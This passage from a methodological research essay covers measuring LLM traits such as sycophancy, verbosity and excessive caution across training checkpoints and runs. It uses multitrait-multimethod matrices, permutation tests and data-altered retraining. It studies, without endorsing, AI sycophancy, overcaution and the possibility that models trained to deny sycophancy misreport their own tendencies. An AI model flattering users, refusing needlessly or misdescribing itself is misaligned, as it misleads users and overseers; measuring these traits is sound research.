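Molenaar concludes that without ergodicity there is no lawful relation between the two kinds of result. Researchers therefore shouldn't infer one from the other, though the two can still agree. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* argues that a formal theory can connect them by predicting both. For instance, one theory might be that flattering training text causes sycophancy. If that is true and both methods measure sycophancy, both scores should rise when such text enters a run, and models trained on more of it should score higher on both. A correlation within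 one run would support the first prediction, but researchers would still have to test the second on different models.

### The same phases in every run

Combining many runs may not solve the problem, even though the sample then contains different models, because runs tend to develop in the same order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included Pythia, GPT-2 and 18 small models of their own, with six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer (the usual design for language models), Mamba and RWKV.

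The researchers recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to more than 110,000 words in their sentences. They then predicted each probability from how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the rest of the sentence.

All the models went through the same three phases, differing mainly in when each phase began. At first their predictions increasingly followed word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of the preceding four words rose sharply, and finally both levelled off. The three predictors explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions at the peak of the frequency phase, and at least half of it from then on, even in the largest models.

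From step 80 on, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated at .93 or more, even between architectures. Correlations this high are fairly easy to reach, because every model learns that some words are rare. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) notes that two models that predict words only by frequency would correlate almost perfectly, even if one were far more confident than the other. The Mamba and RWKV models also trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the study can't show whether different architectures develop sycophancy in the same order.

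But a shared order of development is enough to distort a pooled correlation. Suppose that 80% of the variance in each of two scores comes from a time course that both scores and all runs share, and that the scores have nothing else in common. Their pooled correlation will be .8 whether there are ten runs or a thousand.

Subtracting the average of all runs at each step removes any time course the runs share, however irregular, and requires no capability score. In the invented data, this leaves run A at −1 on the first measure and +1 on the second at every checkpoint, run B at 0 on both, and run C at +1 and −1. The correlation is then −1 instead of .80.

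Comparing runs at the same training step works only if the runs develop at the same rate. If both scores rise during training, a run that is ahead will be above average on both, and the scores will correlate for that reason alone. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, so comparing different sizes at the same step partly compares different phases.

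### Ten seeds for each size

Runs that differ only in their random seed should progress at more similar rates. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of such runs. It adds 45 new models to five existing Pythia runs, making ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training documents are shuffled and packed into sequences.

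Seeds of the same size had similar average accuracy but could get different questions right. On two science tests, the researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about .7 near step 1,000, probably because the models still tended to choose the same wrong answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about .5, where it stayed until the end of training.

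Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy suddenly dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted all checkpoints into five states according to properties of their weights, such as their average size and spread. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their accuracy dropped. They entered one state too early, missed the next, and later returned to an earlier one.

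A few failed runs can produce a strong correlation between two tests that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that scores on the two tests are uncorrelated across eight normal runs, that each test has a standard deviation of 1, and that two failed runs score 5 points lower on both. The failures add .2 × .8 × 5², or 4, to the variance of each test and to their covariance. Each variance is then 5, so the expected correlation is 4/5, or .8. Researchers should report the correlation with and without the failed runs.

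Even without the two outliers, the runs of the largest size also differed in their timing. The steps at which the first three changes of state occurred had a standard deviation of more than 20,000 between seeds, compared with at most 3,500 in the smaller sizes. A permutation test that pairs one run's questionnaire scores with another run's behavioural scores can show how much correlation the common time course produces, but it won't remove the effect of one run being ahead of another.

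### Clean but small differences

Differences between seeds at the same step are still the least confounded source of variance available. The models have the same architecture, have trained on the same amount of text and are at the same point in the learning-rate schedule. They differ little in capability, so capability can explain less of a correlation between two methods. Each run also contributes one independent observation, whereas neighbouring checkpoints within a run are autocorrelated, which makes it hard to tell how many independent observations the run contains.

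However, these differences may be too small to measure. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of model on the same 10,000 texts. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
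| --- | --- |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | .05 to .1 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | .01 to .05 |
| Finished Pythia models with different seeds (410M) | About .1 |
| Finished Pythia models of different sizes | .15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning (median) | .40 |
| Two random models of the same type (median) | .95 |
| Two random models of any type (median) | 2.2 |

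Two finished models with different seeds are about as far apart as two neighbouring checkpoints early in training. Kishino and colleagues estimate KL divergence from a squared distance between models, so the divergence behaves like a variance. It is about 1/22 as large between seeds as between random models. If trait variance were smaller by the same factor, two methods that correlate at .8 across many kinds of model would correlate at only about .15 across seeds. With ten seeds, chance alone would produce correlations up to about ±.65, and narrowing that range to ±.15 would take about 170 runs. These estimates are rough, because a trait may vary more or less than predictions on ordinary text do.

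Fehlauer and colleagues tracked how models trained from different seeds differed during training, using five of the ten seeds for each PolyPythias size. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning which words are common. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and afterwards slowly became more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had been at the start. The figures for the largest size may overstate the differences, because the five seeds include seed 3, an outlier.

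Models trained from different seeds differ most when they can barely use context. This is a problem for a study of sycophancy, because the larger models that could answer a questionnaire may differ least. But predictions varied more between seeds for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for words like "the" and "of", so an average over ordinary text could understate how much the models differ on a choice between "wrong" and "acceptable".

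Even the largest PolyPythias models are probably too small to answer a questionnaire. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. Repeating only the post-training of one base model takes much less compute, but the resulting models all share the same pretraining.

### Models with a shared base

Models built on one base are like species descended from a common ancestor. Closely related species tend to be similar because they inherited the same traits, so biologists can't count each one as an independent observation. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané, 2008) uses a standard model in which a trait takes a random walk along each branch of the family tree, so the covariance between two species is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root.

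For n models from one base, suppose that the shared pretraining makes the trait levels of any two correlate at ρ. For estimating an average, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kishino and colleagues' distances allow a rough guess at ρ. If fine-tuning moves two models .40 away from their base in unrelated directions, they end up .80 apart, compared with 2.2 for random models, so their correlation is 1 − .80/2.2, or .64. Five models from unrelated bases would count as five independent models, but at that correlation five from one base would count as only 1.4, and a hundred from one base as 1.55.

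Adding models cannot raise n_eff above 1/ρ if they all share one base, or above k/ρ if they come from k unrelated bases. Ané proves a general version of this limit. In a study of flower size, 25 plant species were worth only 5.54 independent ones for estimating the size in their common ancestor. In a larger tree, 49 mammal species were worth only 6.11. In both trees, 15 species gave nearly the maximum n_eff when they were chosen to keep the branches that separated earliest.

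These figures apply to averages, but comparing two methods requires a correlation. Ané points out that relations between traits are much easier to estimate than averages. Two sibling species inherited the same starting point, so the differences between them show how the traits changed together after the species separated. Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 method extracts n − 1 independent comparisons of this kind from n species. Five models from one base would provide four comparisons, or five if the researcher also tests the base.

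This result depends on the two traits changing together in the same way on every branch, which may not be true across pretraining and post-training. If post-training teaches models to deny being sycophantic, questionnaire scores and sycophantic behaviour could move in opposite directions after the split, even though they moved together before it. Comparisons between siblings would then reflect only the effects of post-training.

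Bartoszek (2018), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, warns that ignoring shared ancestry makes confidence intervals too narrow. Ignoring it can also create a correlation between two tests. Suppose a researcher gives both tests to ten models, five derived from each of two base models. The averages of the two families will correlate at +1 or −1 unless they are equal on one of the tests, because a straight line always fits two points. If the families differ a lot on both tests, the correlation across all ten models will be strongly positive or strongly negative, although it depends on a single comparison between families. Computing the correlation separately within each family avoids this problem.

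Biologists usually measure the branches of an evolutionary tree in time, but training tokens would be a poor substitute for time in a tree of models. The sibling versions of Olmo 3 share nearly all their training text, so measuring branches in tokens would put ρ close to 1. Yet in Huang and Cai's study, siblings often yielded on quite different moral accounts. Branch length should reflect how much the trait changed along the branch, which may differ between traits.

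## How should a multitrait-multimethod study over checkpoints be run?

No published study seems to have filled a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix using training checkpoints as subjects. The closest studies lack either a second trait or a second method. Huang and Cai measured only sycophancy. They list seven other studies that compared models at several points in training, two of which covered several traits or biases. One of those two measured only behaviour, and the other, by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, used directions in the activations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* applied three tests of sycophancy at each training stage but tested no other trait.

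Researchers have computed such matrices for subjects other than checkpoints. Serapio-García and colleagues used prompted personas and Contreras used his 25 released models, but both correlated one questionnaire with another. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested language models that play users with assigned personalities. It compared three methods on six personality facets, with 75 personas in each of 20 conditions. The convergent correlations averaged .73, and 99% were significantly above zero, so nearly every measure would have passed if judged on these correlations alone. But only 79% were higher than the correlations between measures sharing neither trait nor method, and only 71% were higher than those between different traits measured the same way.

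Low discriminant correlations aren't enough either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two text-analysis tools that build psychological profiles of users. Their scores for the same trait correlated at .06 on average, about as weakly as their scores for different traits. The paper concludes that neither tool systematically confuses the traits, but random scores would produce the same pattern of correlations.

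### Traits, methods and runs

Three traits and three methods give nine measures and 36 correlations. Nine of these are convergent, linking the same trait measured in different ways, nine link different traits measured the same way, and 18 link measures that share neither trait nor method. Sycophancy, verbosity and excessive caution would be reasonable traits because they require roughly similar understanding of a prompt, and there is no obvious reason for them to change at the same points in training. A small pilot should check both assumptions.

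The methods could be a questionnaire, a behavioural test and a projection of activations onto a persona vector. The questionnaire needs equal numbers of forward- and reverse-scored items, and the activations should come from running every checkpoint on the same text.

No two methods should share prompts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* computed its sycophancy direction from the Perez questions and also used them for one of its three behavioural tests. A correlation between the direction and that test could partly reflect the shared questions.

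Methods shouldn't share a judge model either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used a different judge for each test, but all three came from OpenAI and may have similar biases. Contreras didn't let judges rate models from their own provider, which prevents favouritism but doesn't stop one judge's biases from affecting two methods. It is safest to use a judge in only one of the three methods. The questionnaire can be scored from the probabilities of the answer options, and the projection needs no judge once the persona vector exists. If extracting the vector requires a judge to filter texts, that judge should come from a different developer.

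The runs should follow the same recipe and differ only in their random seed. Six runs is a sensible minimum because of the permutation test described below. No public collection includes six pretraining runs of a model that can answer a questionnaire, so the realistic plan is to repeat the post-training of one open base model, such as Olmo 3 7B, with different seeds and save checkpoints at the same steps each time. The conclusions would then apply to post-training from that base model. The activation method could be tried first on the PolyPythias runs, which would take little compute.

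### Admission rules

Researchers should decide which checkpoints to include before they see any trait scores, because otherwise they could drop the ones that spoil the agreement. Huang and Cai provide a useful starting point. They gave every checkpoint questions with known answers and marked those that failed. For their main comparison of released models, they also required each model's item-level results to be similar when they swapped the order of the answer options. If r is the correlation between the two halves of such a comparison, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of both halves together:

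reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

Huang and Cai required a median of at least .5, which corresponds to a correlation of .33 between the halves. They also required at least 60% of sampled replies to contain a usable verdict.

These rules have to be precise. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the reliability of capitulation across answer orders was −.01 when Huang and Cai used probabilities and .71 when they used log-odds. The choice of scale changed the outcome of their reliability check in 7 of 36 cases. For the released Apertus v1 8B model, reliability was .98 across two wordings of the user's opinion but only .09 across answer orders, so a researcher who varied only the wording would have missed the problem.

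Huang and Cai also required a minimum level of deference, which suited their aim of mapping an existing effect. In a correlation study, the same rule would remove the least sycophantic checkpoints and so reduce the trait variance. Such a study should admit checkpoints based on comprehension and reliability, regardless of their trait level.

Their reliability check concerns differences between items within a model, while an MTMM study needs reliable differences between checkpoints. To estimate this reliability, researchers can split each test in half, score both halves at every checkpoint, and correlate the two series of scores. They should also correlate the changes in the two halves' scores between checkpoints.

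### Spacing and capability

Researchers can choose the spacing between checkpoints by first running a pilot, in which they test closely spaced checkpoints from one run and compute the autocorrelation of each measure at several distances. When neighbouring scores are highly correlated, testing only every tenth checkpoint loses little information and frees most of the budget for additional runs or test items.

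Every run needs checkpoints at the same token counts, so that researchers can pair them. Within a training stage, even spacing is best.

At each checkpoint, the researchers should also record the loss on a fixed text and the score on a comprehension check that uses the same format as the trait tests. They can add both to the matrix as rows, so that readers can see whether a questionnaire score correlates more strongly with comprehension than with sycophantic behaviour. Showing these rows is more transparent than publishing only partial correlations.

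### Pairing scores from different runs

In 2021, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. According to The Transmitter, he was mocking a common mistake in his field, which is to treat a correlation between brain recordings and behaviour as meaningful when both drift slowly during a session. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten ways of handling this problem on simulated recordings.

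The usual significance test gave false positives in all 1,000 simulations with unrelated signals. Cross-validation, which fits a prediction on part of the data and tests it on the rest, gave false positives in all simulations when the test points were scattered through the session, and in 54% to 92% when they came in blocks. Removing the autocorrelation with a simple statistical model still left too many false positives, because the drifts didn't follow the model. Differencing is a method of this kind, so a low false-positive rate on random walks doesn't guarantee a low one on real training runs.

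The session permutation test worked in all of Harris's simulations. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, had used a similar idea, comparing each neuron's activity with behaviour from its own session and from other sessions. For training, each run takes the place of a session. Let A_s be the series of questionnaire scores in run s, and B_s the series of behavioural scores in the same run. With S runs, the average matched correlation is

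T = (1/S) Σ r(A_s, B_s)

The researcher then shuffles the behavioural series among the runs, so that one run's questionnaire scores are paired with another run's behavioural scores at the same training steps, and recomputes the average. The p-value is the share of all possible arrangements, including the true one, whose average is at least T.

The correlation for mismatched pairs includes every effect that the recipe has on all models, such as a jump in both scores at the start of SFT, but no effect that occurred in only one run. If matched pairs correlate at .90 and mismatched pairs at .84, only the difference of .06 is evidence specific to a run.

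The scores published in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are enough for a small demonstration. The table below shows the correlation between each model's Perez and ELEPHANT scores across the base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints. These correlations are not in the paper.

| Perez score from | ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
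| Olmo 3 7B | .71 | .76 | .73 |
| Tülu 3 8B | .90 | .95 | .91 |

The matched correlations between the two sycophancy tests, on the diagonal, average .89, but the mismatched ones average .88. Nearly all of the agreement comes from both scores rising between the base model and SFT in every family. One of the five shuffled arrangements has a higher average than the true one. With four stages and three different recipes, this comparison can't settle whether the two tests agree, but it shows that a correlation of .89 can be weak evidence of agreement.

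The number of runs limits the smallest p-value the test can produce. Three runs have six arrangements, so p can't be lower than .17. Harris recommends at least five runs, which have 120 arrangements and allow a p-value as low as .008. A matrix with three traits and three methods has nine convergent correlations to test. Dividing the .05 threshold by nine gives .0056, which takes at least six runs (720 arrangements) to reach.

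Detecting a moderate excess may take more runs. Correlations between unrelated random walks have a standard deviation of nearly .5, so their average over eight runs has a standard error of about .18. A true excess of .35 would then have about a 50% chance of reaching significance at the .05 level, and 16 runs would raise that chance to about 80%. Correlating changes between checkpoints can reduce the number of runs needed. If each run provides 19 independent changes, the standard error for eight runs is about .08.

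The test allows any degree of dependence between neighbouring checkpoints, but it assumes that the runs are independent and interchangeable, so that any pairing would be equally likely if the two methods were unrelated. Runs of different model sizes are not interchangeable, because size could affect the course of both scores. The series must also have the same length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, which used the test on real recordings, cut every session to the length of the shortest. It also drew 1,000 random permutations instead of using all of them, which is more practical when there are many sessions.

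A significant excess could also arise because some runs learn faster than others. A general difference in learning speed would tend to raise the discriminant correlations too, so researchers should also compute the excess for those.

Harris warns that the permutation test can't be used for partial correlations and describes another approximate test for them. For each pair of runs, the test removes from one run's behavioural series whatever a linear combination of the two runs' capability series can predict. It then checks whether the remainder correlates more strongly with that run's own questionnaire scores than with the other run's.

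If there is only one run, Harris's linear shift test is the best alternative. It checks whether two series agree better when aligned than when one is shifted several steps forwards or backwards. In his simulations it gave false results less than 3% of the time, but it requires one of the series to be stationary, and scores along a training run rarely are.

### A worked matrix

The next table shows invented numbers for a study with eight runs of 20 checkpoints each. It includes only two traits and two methods to keep it small. The correlations below the diagonal are raw and averaged over the runs. Those above the diagonal are correlations of the changes between checkpoints, calculated after subtracting the average of all runs at each step.

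| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Verbosity, questionnaire | Sycophancy, behaviour | Verbosity, behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | | .25 | .35 | .05 |
| Verbosity, questionnaire | .89 | | .08 | .30 |
| Sycophancy, behaviour | .90 | .85 | | .10 |
| Verbosity, behaviour | .86 | .88 | .87 | |

The raw convergent correlations, .90 for sycophancy and .88 for verbosity, are higher than the .86 and .85 between measures that share neither trait nor method. But the differences are only .02 to .05, far too small to trust with a few effective observations per run. All six raw correlations are high, which suggests that something common to the four measures, such as growing comprehension, explains most of the correlation. Verbosity also fails Campbell and Fiske's comparison with different traits measured the same way, because its convergent correlation of .88 is lower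 than the .89 between the questionnaire's two scales.

The correction lowers the convergent correlations to .35 and .30, and the two correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method to .05 and .08. The corrected correlations are better evidence than the uncorrected ones. The eight runs contain 152 changes. If successive changes are independent, subtracting the average at each step leaves about 133 independent changes, and chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±.17. The standard error of the difference between two of these correlations is about .11, so the sycophancy questionnaire correlates clearly more strongly with sycophantic behaviour than with wordy behaviour.

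The result for verbosity is weaker. Its convergent correlation of .30 is about two standard errors above .08, but only slightly higher than the .25 between the questionnaire's two scales. Some habit in how the models answer questionnaires probably remained after the correction. The behavioural test doesn't seem to have this problem, since its two scores correlate at only .10.

The study should also report a between-run matrix, which correlates the runs' average scores, side by side with the raw and differenced matrices. It is the only one of the three that concerns differences between models. With eight runs, chance can produce correlations up to about ±.74, so this matrix will usually be inconclusive, but publishing it lets others add runs later.

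Correlations in real data can shift in a similar way. *EviDial* (2026) reports judgements, made under five protocols, of whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at .738 on average, and judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol at .309. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these correlations to .620 and −.069, so much of the apparent relation between symptoms came from general differences between participants.

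In the paper's Chinese-language data, the two averages were .84 and .51. In its English-language data they were .55 and .05, so the English data distinguish the symptoms better despite their lower convergent correlation.

Subtracting each subject's average over all traits is not a good correction for a study with three traits. If k traits are unrelated and vary equally, the subtraction alone makes them correlate at −1/(k − 1). This is −.125 for nine traits but −.5 for three, which would make the discriminant correlations look much better than they are. Subtracting the average of all runs at each step, as in the invented study, doesn't mix the traits.

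### Training stages as occasions

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends Campbell and Fiske's framework. It models each combination of trait and method as a latent variable, estimated from several indicators such as groups of questionnaire items. It then uses the correlations between these latent variables instead of those between observed scores, which removes measurement error. The extended framework also turns Campbell and Fiske's comparisons into statistical tests. For example, it estimates the average convergent correlation minus the average discriminant correlation, with a standard error.

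Marsh and colleagues also allow the second dimension of the matrix to be something other than methods, such as raters, school subjects or occasions. In a training study, the runs would take the place of people, and the training stages would be the occasions. The matrix would show whether runs that are more sycophantic after SFT are still more sycophantic after DPO, and whether sycophancy after SFT correlates more strongly with sycophancy after DPO than with verbosity after DPO. Runs could keep their order on a trait across stages even if the method measures that trait badly, so the study would also need several methods.

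The framework needs a lot of data. Its demonstration used 18,047 students, with five traits measured in each of five school subjects. For three traits and three methods with three indicators each, the model would have to estimate 27 loadings, 27 error variances and 36 correlations. The effective sample size of one training run is often below 15. Even 15 fully independent checkpoints couldn't determine the covariance matrix of 27 indicators, because 15 observations can vary in at most 14 independent directions. Adding neighbouring checkpoints might let the software produce estimates, but they wouldn't be trustworthy.

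Models that also include separate factors for the methods are even less stable. Marsh and colleagues note that the best-known of these models often fails to converge or produces negative variance estimates, even on data simulated to fit it.

A small study can still use parts of the framework. A simple correction for measurement error is to divide a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the changes in the invented sycophancy scores have reliabilities of .5 and .6, the correlation of .35 becomes .35/√(.5 × .6), or .64, after correction. Resampling whole runs can give standard errors for the differences between correlations, although these would be rough with only eight runs.

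Marsh and colleagues also describe a profile-similarity index, which measures whether the traits relate to one another in the same pattern under each method. It correlates the list of trait correlations from one method with the list from another. With three traits, each list has only three entries, so two lists of random numbers would correlate above .9 about one time in seven. Five traits give ten entries, which makes the index much more useful.

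### Restarting training on altered data

The most direct way to separate a trait from training time is to change the trait deliberately. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for doing this with any behaviour that depends on training data. Researchers choose test items and a stretch of training, find the documents in that stretch that might affect the behaviour, and change them. They then restart training from the checkpoint just before the stretch and compare the new model with the original. Restarting requires both the weights and the optimiser state, which is the record of earlier updates that the training algorithm uses to determine the next ones. Not every public checkpoint includes the optimiser state.

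For an MTMM study, researchers could restart several copies from one checkpoint and give each copy a different mixture of text. With three traits, each at a high or low dose, there are eight possible mixtures:

| Branch | Sycophantic text | Wordy text | Overcautious text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | High | Low | Low |
| 3 | Low | High | Low |
| 4 | Low | Low | High |
| 5 | High | High | Low |
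| 6 | High | Low | High |
| 7 | Low | High | High |
| 8 | High | High | High |

All eight models trained for the same length of time, so training time can't explain their differences. The doses are also unrelated by design. If the questionnaire's sycophancy score rises with the dose of wordy text, either the questionnaire fails to separate the two traits or wordy text makes models more sycophantic. The behavioural test can help decide which.

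Researchers can then partly control the amount of trait variance. If the high dose raises the trait by four times the standard deviation of each method's error, two methods that measure the trait should correlate at .8. Eight branches are still few, but training four seeds of each would give 32 models and narrow the range of correlations expected by chance from ±.74 to about ±.35.

Harris's most reliable method requires the experimenter to generate one of the two series at random. A training team could do this by randomly varying the amount of sycophantic text from one stretch of training to the next, then testing whether questionnaire scores follow the actual schedule better than other schedules drawn in the same way. This would work even with a single run, because the researchers know how the schedule was generated. It would also support a causal conclusion, which the permutation test across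 runs can't.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) show that adjusting data during training is feasible. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments during that one training run, altering 1.8% of the tokens. In one experiment, a program measured every 1,000 steps how well the model knew certain invented facts, then changed how often those facts appeared in the data to bring the measurement to a target of .08. The final measurement was .05. A trait study could use the same approach, but the program shouldn't adjust the data based on a method under comparison, because that method's errors would then influence the trait.

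Bordt and Pawelczyk found hardly any interaction between their experiments, but those mostly concerned knowledge, memorisation and privacy, and traits may interact more. For example, flattering replies could easily be longer than blunt ones, so the texts for different doses of sycophancy should have the same average length. Bordt and Pawelczyk also provide software for continuing the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models.

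Adding text is probably easier than removing it. Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing ways of searching for relevant documents don't fully explain why a model can answer a factual question. Sycophancy is harder to search for than a fact, so trying to delete all sycophantic text would miss much of it. Large deletions also change the mix of topics and words, which can itself affect the scores. SFT is a convenient stage for the experiment because its data consist of complete replies that researchers can rewrite. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* scored training datasets with its sycophancy direction, the four highest-scoring in every model family were SFT datasets.

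The added text shouldn't resemble any of the tests. If it includes assistants describing themselves as agreeable, the questionnaire score may rise because the model has learned the description. Examples of sycophantic replies without any self-description would make a harder test, because the model would have to describe a tendency it had learned only from examples.
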